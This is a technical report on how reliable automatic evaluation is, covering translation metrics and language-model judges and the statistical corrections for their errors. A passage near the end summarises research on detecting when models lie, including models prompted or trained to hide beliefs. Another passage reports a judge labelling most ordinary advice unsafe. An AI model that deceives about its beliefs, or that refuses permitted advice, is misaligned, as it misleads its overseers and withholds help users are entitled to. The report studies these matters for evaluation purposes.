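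Translation metrics are much less reliable on single segments. At a reliability of 0.3, the same half-standard-deviation gap between groups would produce a difference of 0.35. People who use metric scores to judge single translations therefore usually can't ignore the conflict between the two invariances, although psychologists with a good questionnaire often can.

Borsboom and colleagues describe another complication. When a test turns graded ability into a pass or fail verdict, its sensitivity and specificity will generally differ between groups, even if the test satisfies measurement invariance. In their example, everyone deserves to pass, but borderline people, who are only just good enough, have a 16% chance of failing by mistake, while the others have a 2% chance. In a group with 80% borderline cases, 13% fail wrongly, compared with 5% in a group with 20%.

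The same could happen when a judge decides whether a translation is acceptable. The better system probably has fewer borderline translations among its acceptable ones, so the judge's sensitivity will be higher for that system. Its unacceptable translations are more likely to be near misses, so the judge's specificity will be lower. In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, Borsboom and colleagues found differences in sensitivity of 5 to 10 percentage points. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, as in the example of A and B, is therefore a special case. This matters for methods that use sensitivity and specificity to correct a judge's scores.

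### The same conflict in risk scores

Algorithmic fairness researchers reached a parallel result while studying COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. In this report's terms, ProPublica objected to a failure of measurement invariance, while the defenders pointed to predictive invariance.

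Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The quantities in the dispute are linked by the equation

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where p is the share of people who reoffend and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who do. If PPV is the same in both groups and p is not, the false positive rate and the sensitivity can't both be the same.

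The equation also shows how a judge would have to treat systems A and B for "correct" to mean the same thing for both. Suppose an accepted answer must have a 90% chance of being right for either system, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. It would then have to accept 4 × (0.1/0.9) × 0.9 = 40% of A's wrong answers but only 4% of B's. This judge would accept 80% of A's answers and 30% of B's, which are exactly the systems' true accuracy rates, even though accepting fewer of B's wrong answers seems unfair to B.

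In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version for scores meant as probabilities. They required the scores to be accurate as probabilities within each group, and people with the same outcome to receive the same average score in both groups. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. Developers therefore can't tune an imperfect judge to meet both conditions for systems of clearly different quality.

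### Choosing between the two

Borsboom and colleagues prefer measurement invariance as the definition of an unbiased test. Otherwise, they argue, an intelligence test could count as unbiased even though equally intelligent people from different groups could expect different scores. They also object that predictive invariance depends on an arbitrary choice of what to predict, such as college grades in a particular year. This second objection is weaker for AI evaluation, where the goal is usually to predict the quality of the output itself.

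The paper also quotes the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes tests used for measurement from tests used as contests. A doctor should use everything known about a patient's group to interpret a test result, but a selection panel should not use parents' education to choose between two applicants with equal scores. A company deciding whether to publish a translation should consider the system's record, because a score of 0.7 may mean one major error or two, depending on the system. But a leaderboard is a contest, and adjusting its scores in this way would give systems an advantage based on their reputation.

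Researchers estimating a new system's quality from judge scores have to decide which property to assume. Von Däniken and colleagues follow the reasoning of *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024), which used simulations to examine the error caused by a wrong choice. Wu and Resnick wanted to estimate how common something is in a dataset, such as toxic comments on a website, using a classifier checked against labels on an earlier dataset. They generated data in which one of the two properties held and estimated the share of positive cases under each assumption.

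| Property that held | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming measurement invariance | Estimate assuming predictive invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement invariance | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Measurement invariance | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Predictive invariance | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Predictive invariance | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption put the estimate off by 3 to 7 points with a strong classifier and made it useless with a weak one. Wrongly assuming predictive invariance keeps estimates close to those for the earlier data, while wrongly assuming measurement invariance exaggerates changes and can push estimates to 0% or 100%. In the example of A and B, using the shared curve would give a perfect system an estimated accuracy of only 84%.

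Neither assumption is safe for the outputs of AI systems. Measurement invariance requires one system's wrong answers to be as easy to spot as another's. Predictive invariance can fail even though an answer's text settles whether it is right, no matter which system wrote it, because quite different texts can get the same score, as Wu and Resnick point out. If a judge gives 0.8 both to short correct answers and to long, plausible wrong ones, a score of 0.8 is less likely to indicate a correct answer from a system that writes more of the wrong ones. Developers can find out whether this is happening only by checking labelled outputs from the new system.

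### Favouritism between two systems

Many evaluations ask which of two outputs is better instead of scoring each one. For these, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of whether a metric's mistakes favour one side. A system's margin is the number of comparisons it wins minus the number it loses. The Favi-Score for the first system is

Φ = (its margin by the metric − its margin by human preference) / number of comparisons on which the metric and people disagree

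Turning a loss into a win changes the margin by 2, and turning a tie into a win changes it by 1, so the Favi-Score runs from −2 to 2. Suppose people prefer the first system in 100 comparisons, prefer the second in 100 and call 100 ties. A metric that matches these judgments except for turning ten of the first system's losses into wins is 97% accurate, but its ten errors shift the margin by 20, so its Favi-Score is 20/10 = 2. A metric that reverses ten preferences in each direction is only 93% accurate, but its Favi-Score is 0 and its results correctly show the systems as level. A metric with a score of 0 always preserves the human margin, and therefore the order of the two systems.

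In English-to-German data from WMT's 2022 round, COMET-22 consistently underrated a set of human translations, which people had ranked joint top, and strongly overrated the QUARTZ_TuneReranking system. It also underrated the M2M100 system. The rankings alone could not have revealed this, because M2M100 came last in both the human and metric ratings.

Some of the measured favouritism may come from ties. People preferred the system Online-W to JDExploreAcademy on 24.1% of segments and the reverse on 18.6%, so they rated the two equal on 57.3%. COMET-22 almost never gives ties, and it preferred Online-W on 57.5% of segments and JDExploreAcademy on 42.2%. Online-W's margin was 5.5 points in the human ratings and 15.3 points with COMET-22, but Φ for this pair can be at most about 0.17, because nearly every human tie counts as a disagreement. If Online-W's translations were slightly better in many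 of those ties, COMET-22 may have been detecting real differences that the human ratings did not capture.

The Favi-Score has the same difficulty as SysDep with systems of unequal quality. If the judge with equal error rates compares A and B on 100 questions, A's true margin is 80 − 30 = 50, but the judge gives it a margin of 74 − 34 = 40. If the two systems' answers are right or wrong independently of each other, the judge's preference is wrong on about 18.6 questions. A's Favi-Score is therefore (40 − 50)/18.6 = −0.54, which looks like clear favouritism towards B.

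Von Däniken and colleagues present the Favi-Score as a diagnostic to use alongside accuracy, and it provides separate information. Across all the system pairs they studied, the score had almost no correlation with accuracy on single comparisons (−0.01) and a weak one with whether the metric picked the right system (−0.25). A large value is a good reason to read the outputs on which the metric and people disagree, but it doesn't show why they disagree.

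### Holding true quality constant

Testing measurement invariance directly requires outputs known to be equally good, and matching them by human rating isn't quite enough because ratings contain errors too. Among translations rated −5, those from a better system will tend to be truly better, so even a perfectly invariant metric would give them higher scores. Borsboom and colleagues note that the same data can suggest a bias against one group when researchers predict quality from scores, and against the other when they predict scores from quality.

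*XQ-MEval* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing translations at set quality levels. It tests whether metrics treat languages alike, using 102 English sentences with carefully checked translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors, such as an omission or a mistranslated phrase, and native speakers removed the unsuitable ones. The researchers then combined the remaining errors to make translations with zero to five errors each, so that a German translation with two errors could be compared with a Japanese translation with two.

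The metrics gave different scores to translations with the same number of errors in different languages, and their scores also fell at different rates as errors were added. Yet for seven of the metrics, ranking artificial systems by their average score over nine languages still agreed closely with their intended quality, with a Kendall's τ of 0.83 to 0.90. A τ of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs were ordered correctly, so a researcher who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect a difference between languages. Rescaling the scores separately for each language reduced the problem.

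The design treats any two major errors as equally harmful, so some of the measured bias could be a real difference in how much an error damages a sentence in each language. The design is also harder to apply to translation systems, because inserted errors don't reproduce the differences in style and typical mistakes that could lead a metric to favour one system.

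## Why language-model judges err more on some models than others

Language-model judges are often consistently biased toward some systems over others, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured this bias on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five judges from three companies compared the same answers, which came from nine models released in 2025. The table shows how far each judge's average score for a company's models was above or below the voters' score, where a win counts as 100 points, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0.

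| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

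Some of this may arise because any imperfect judge rates models too close to the average. Voters ranked the three Anthropic models last, so a judge that often guessed would seem to favour them. But guessing can't explain why Opus 5.5 also overrated Google's models, which voters ranked first and fourth, or underrated the Mistral and Alibaba models in the middle of the ranking.

A judge can rank systems well and still be strongly biased for or against some of them. Flash-Lite's ranking of the nine models matched the voters' with a Kendall's τ of 0.89, tied for the best result, even though it scored Google's models 15.5 points too high and Anthropic's 11 points too low. Voters already ranked Google's models near the top and Anthropic's at the bottom, so this bias mostly widened the gap between them. It could easily decide the winner between two models of similar quality. Han and Kim note that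 JuStRank, an earlier comparison of 48 judge set-ups by Gera and colleagues (2025), also showed that how well a judge makes single verdicts can differ from how well it ranks systems.

In 23 pairs of models, one model won at least 60% of the votes. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the voters' choice reliably in 8 of these pairs, and GPT-6 Luna failed in 16. Users don't always prefer the correct answer, so a judge that disagrees with the votes may sometimes be right. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor results.

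### Own and familiar text

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text from a related model than to text from an unrelated one. If a judge gives more probable text higher scores, it will favour its own answers and those of related models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for this with four families of open-weight (downloadable) models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. No judge assessed its own answers. The obvious measure of favouritism, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen, which wrote the best answers, had a bias of 16 points, and Yi, which wrote the worst, had a bias of about zero.

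They therefore compared how often different judges preferred the same family's answers. With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% when the other families were. Yi's answers won 49.7% when Yi was the judge and 42.1% when the others were, so both families favoured their own answers by 7.6 points. All four families showed this preference, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce it.

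Judges assigned about twice as much probability per word to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. That fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because related models may share other traits that correlate with familiarity.

Studies that use human ratings as the reference also find that judges favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' scores with expert ratings of answers from nine models and found that judges favoured both their own answers and those of models in the same family. Arena (2026), which runs Chatbot Arena, found that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer them.

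Some of what looks like self-preference is a lack of skill. Researchers usually look for harmful self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one. A judge tends to find those questions hard, so it might vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's bad answer with a similarly bad one from another model and measuring how the vote changed. The table gives results for AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, where a panel of three other language models decided which answer was worse. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

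| Judge | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Chance of voting for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

The smallest judge was guessing. The largest Qwen judge was much better at rejecting other models' bad answers, but it was more than twice as likely to vote for a bad answer if it had written that answer itself. Across the experiments, which reproduced four earlier studies, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for, on average, about 90% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

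Self-preference seems to be real but smaller than early studies suggested, and it varies too much to predict from which company made the judge. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down by 13.6 points relative to other companies' models. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but a very large preference for a competitor's. Choosing a judge from a different company than the model being assessed would not have prevented that second preference.

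### Errors the judge shares with the model

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own view of what is right. If it makes the same mistakes as the model it is assessing, it will accept the model's wrong answers.

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and accepts every model answer that matches its own. The judge, model A and model B each get 100 questions wrong, but A shares 60 of its errors with the judge and B shares only 16.

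| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 60 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 40 of 900 | 84 of 900 |
| All answers the judge accepts | 920 | 832 |
| Correct verdicts | 900 | 900 |

The two models are equally good, but the judge gives A a score of 92% and B a score of 83%. Its verdicts are 90% accurate for each model, so here even local accuracy doesn't show the bias, though sensitivity and specificity do.

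The overlaps in this example correspond to error correlations of 0.56 and 0.07. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports these values for language models choosing the better of two answers in RewardBench, a dataset with trusted labels. The correlation averaged 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and was 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Both values measure errors that judges share with each other, so applying them to a judge and the model it assesses is an extrapolation. Awuni and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

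Shared errors also make a panel of judges less informative. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, and the average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

In up to 28% of comparisons, one side's lead was statistically significant under a test that treated every vote as independent but not under one that allowed for shared errors.

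Using judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding weaker judges helped more. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate, with a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

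Even when judges agree with one another, their verdicts therefore still need to be checked against reference labels. Han and Kim report that in Arena's study, when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Part of that disagreement is probably due to noise in single votes. In Han and Kim's own data, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs of models where voters had a statistically significant preference, including the one pair that both got wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two OpenAI judges agreed on 76% of 29 tasks, but without reference labels that figure can't show how often either was right.

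*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to separate quality from preferences the judges share, such as a liking for long answers, without using labels. For numerical scores, it looks for hidden factors that move many judges' scores together and normally treats the strongest as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8%. If the judges' shared bias were stronger than their shared sense of quality, the method could treat the bias as quality, so a small set of human ratings is still a useful check.

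### Models stronger than the judge

When a judge is no better than the model it assesses, its rejections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In the yes-or-no example, the judge rejects 40 of A's right answers and 40 of its wrong ones, and 84 of each for B. If a better model, C, gets only 50 questions wrong and shares 20 of those errors with the judge, the judge rejects 30 of C's wrong answers and 80 of its right ones. It accepts the other 890, so C scores 89%, below A's 92%, even though C is right 95% of the time.

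Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it assesses, correcting its bias can reduce the number of reference labels needed by at most half, according to Han and Kim's summary. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. Dorner and colleagues also showed that a judge's bias can change rankings even when its accuracy is high.

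A judge's ability matters most on hard questions with definite answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 83% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, GPT-4o agreed 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. The MT-Bench results alone would give a developer little reason to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-4o.

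More capable judges don't always agree with people more often. In Han and Kim's study, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the votes less often than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this explanation.

### Systems tuned to the metric

Developers can raise a system's score on a metric by much more than they improve its output if they use that metric to build the system. For example, they can use it to select training data, or have a translation system generate several candidates and keep the one the metric scores highest. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones.

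Suppose the candidate translations' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Choosing the best of ten candidates by the metric raises the average score by 7.7 points but true quality by only 2.8. The other 4.9 points come from picking translations that the metric overrates. If a second metric had errors of the same size and shared half of its error variance with the first, it would show a gain of 5.2 points, almost twice the real gain.

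Pombal and colleagues also found that interference strongly distorted scores from related metrics that nobody had tuned for, so switching to a similar metric for the final evaluation is not a safe remedy. Their correction, MintAdjust, ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics on most language pairs in the 2024 WMT data.

The WMT organisers released an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) also warns that some systems might have inflated scores because their developers had optimised them for the metrics in the ranking. To reduce this problem, the organisers combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges. But trained metrics tend to agree with one another, and some participants had used the judges' scoring method, GEMBA-ESA, as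 a reward in training.

Laniqo's English-to-Czech scores varied widely between evaluation tools. It had the second-highest score from XCOMET, but at least 29 systems scored higher than it did when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The other judge, Command A, also gave it a low score. Tuning Laniqo to trained metrics would produce this pattern, but the scores alone can't prove that this happened.

Human ratings determined the official ranking, but they could not fully undo the effect of inflated scores. The organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair, and they used the automatic ranking to choose those systems. A tuned system could therefore take another system's place in the human evaluation.

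### Judges validated on other tasks and older models

Developers often choose a judge for its results on a public benchmark, but those results may not carry over to their own task. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top two on all three benchmarks.

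The ranks exaggerate some of the changes. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a κ between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbouring judges were less than 0.01 apart on average, so chance could easily reorder them. JudgeBench separates the judges much better, with κ ranging from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama's raw agreement there was 66%, 30 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With 350 questions, the standard error of Llama's figure is only about 2.5 points, so the difference in skill is clearly real, even though MT-Bench largely hides it.

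A judge's validation can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examined judges trained on the answers of existing models. Most had trouble judging answers from newer models but judged those from older models fairly well, and all did somewhat worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. Newer answers may be harder to judge, or just unlike the training data. Continued training made judges' performance more balanced across older and newer answers, which suggests unfamiliarity is at least part of the problem.

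### Length, order and formatting

Newer judges seem to have lost some of the preference for long answers that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) identified as a weakness of the method. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011. These values are oddly small, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias still differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's. Its results suggest that formatting is a larger concern, since judges' style bias could disadvantage models trained on text with fewer headings and lists.

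Some judges also favour answers in a particular position. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 19.2 with Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were highly repeatable, so running it again would not have exposed the problem. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring either system, but it can discard much of the evidence. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its choice when the order was reversed, which happened in 55.4% of pairs.

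### Safety grading and lie detection

Safety judges are more consistent on openly harmful content than on professional advice. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade GPT-4o-mini's responses to about 350 requests. Most requests asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime or similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave warnings. The study had no reference labels, so it measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

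The judges applied very different standards to advice. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 81% of the advice requests safe, while Gemma 3 27B labeled only 13% safe and most of the rest as having both safe and harmful uses. Haiku 4.5 stood out by labeling most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. On violence and similar subjects, every judge labeled fewer than 10% of the requests safe.

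Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same, using Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. For verdicts on whether a response was safe, α ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 across the six judges on violence, and from 0.09 to 0.58 across five of them on advice. It was undefined for the sixth, GPT-4o-mini, which was grading its own responses and gave every piece of advice the same verdict.

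Raw agreement overstated Command A's consistency. Its safety verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its α was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every response the same verdict and would have matched itself almost as often by chance. Consistency also varied by criterion and was generally lowest for cultural sensitivity.

The study used responses from only one model, so it can't show directly that judges are less reliable on some models than others. But models differ in how they handle risky requests. A model that refuses them is easy to judge, while the score of one that gives detailed financial advice depends on verdicts that vary with the judge and the language.

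Lie detectors, which try to identify statements that a model represents as false, also work better on some models than on others. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that led the models to lie. One detector was a language-model judge that read the model's written reasoning. The others used the probabilities the model assigned to words or the activity inside its network. All four worked better on more capable models, so an average over all 31 would overstate their accuracy on the weakest. By contrast, when a judge checks answers to problems it can't solve itself, it does worse on more capable models.

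The reference labels are also hard to establish. Researchers often test detectors on models trained to lie, but Cooney and Africa found that many of these models don't verifiably hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding. A detector that reports no lie may be right even though the test counts it as wrong. Cooney and Africa built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a hidden belief, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

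## Correcting judge scores with labelled examples

If developers know how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, they can remove the resulting bias from its overall score with simple algebra. They estimate these error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that have both reference labels and the judge's verdicts. Because labels are expensive, developers may label only one model's answers and reuse the error rates for every other model. If the judge's error rates differ between models, this shared calibration can make a comparison less accurate than one based on the raw scores.

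### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are right, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the right answers and 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

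p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − q₀) + θJ

where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong. Each extra point of true accuracy raises the pass rate by only J points. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. It passes 60% of the answers from a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% of those from a model that is right 90% of the time. The raw pass rate is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above that. For the first model, the correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 50%, which is its true accuracy.

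Dividing by J also magnifies random error. If the judge marks n answers and the calibration set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

For the model that is right 50% of the time, 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled answers of each kind give a standard error of 5.2 points. Even unlimited verdicts would reduce it only to 4.6, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain. A developer who ignored the judge and averaged the labels of 200 randomly chosen answers would get a smaller standard error of 3.5 points.

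Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and verdicts are unlimited, J has to be at least 0.71, so both rates must be at least about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their general condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

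The correction removed the bias in their main experiment, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to estimate how often voters preferred each of six older models. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, but the corrected ones were close to the true rates on average. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The calibration labels covered a random tenth of the same comparisons, so the experiment didn't test whether error rates carry over from one model to another.

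In their main analysis, Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of the judge accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. This is measurement invariance for right-or-wrong verdicts. If the assumption holds, the calibration answers can come from a much better or worse model than the one being assessed. In a simulation, the model under test was right 50% of the time, while the share of right answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods compared, only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased across that range.

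Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that developers use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers. This is a weak argument, because the same judge can have different error rates on models that write differently. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could violate the assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, for example, correcting each group and then combining the results. This would deal with a known influence such as length, but not with one that nobody had thought to measure.

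The method also works for grades. It uses a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve each grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades on a six-point scale. It gave "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 items on average, when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. The table has 36 entries, so the calibration set needs enough examples of every grade.

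### When error rates differ between models

The following invented example shows what happens when a judge is less willing to accept one model's right answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Raw pass rate | 66% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 65.6% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 70% | 75% |

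The raw scores put the models in the wrong order, with A ahead by 3.5 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases A's lead to 4.4 points. B's score has to be corrected with B's own error rates to recover its true accuracy of 75%, since (0.625 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 0.75.

Shared calibration can't repair a wrong order. When both models have the same q₀ and J in the formula, q₀ cancels out of the difference:

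corrected gap = raw gap / J

J is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw one, and it is larger unless the judge is perfect. The formula assumes that the judge's errors have shrunk the true gap, so it enlarges the raw gap to compensate. But some of the raw gap may come from the judge's error rates differing between the models, and the formula enlarges that part too.

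Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If a model's own rates are q₁ and q₀, and a developer corrects its score with another model's rates, q₁′ and q₀′, the corrected score is off by

[θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J′

where J′ is the other model's J. For model B this is 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.9)/0.8 = −9.4 points. If J′ were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same difference in sensitivity would put the score off by 37.5 points. Fiedler also shows that this amplification isn't peculiar to the Rogan-Gladen formula. Any method that recovers the true gap from the raw gap using shared error rates has to divide by J.

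### PPI++

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a large number of cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method by adding a setting, λ, that controls how much weight the predictions get. For a judge's verdicts, the estimate of a model's accuracy is

accuracy in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on the other answers − pass rate in the labelled sample)

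The first term is a sound estimate by itself, and the second adjusts it in case the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer labels 200 of model A's answers and finds that 67% are right. The judge accepts 63% of these answers but 66% of the rest, so the labelled answers are probably slightly worse than the others. With λ = 0.75, the estimate rises to 0.67 + 0.75 × (0.66 − 0.63) ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

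If λ is 0, the judge has no influence. When there are many more verdicts than labels, the most precise choice is

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

which is 0.75 for model A. As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable instead. The table compares the methods' approximate standard errors for a model that is right 70% of the time. It assumes 200 labelled answers from that model, unlimited verdicts, and equal sensitivity and specificity.

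| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Labels alone (points) | Rogan-Gladen (points) | PPI++ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 17.3 | 3.2 |

With the best judge, PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as 500. Dorner and colleagues' twofold limit doesn't apply here, because the judge is more accurate than the model. With the weakest judge, PPI++ is no worse than using the labels alone, and hardly better, while the Rogan-Gladen correction is much worse.

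Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this advantage holds generally for right-or-wrong verdicts. In large samples, even the original method, with λ fixed at 1, has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. With the best λ, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions about the data.

These results require the labelled and unlabelled answers to come from the same distribution. The judge's pass rates on the two sets then differ only by chance, and the adjustment averages zero whatever the judge's biases. If the labelled answers come from a different model, the pass rates differ for other reasons too. Using A's labels and λ = 0.75 to estimate B's accuracy would give 0.70 + 0.75 × (0.625 − 0.66) = 67%, well below the true 75%.

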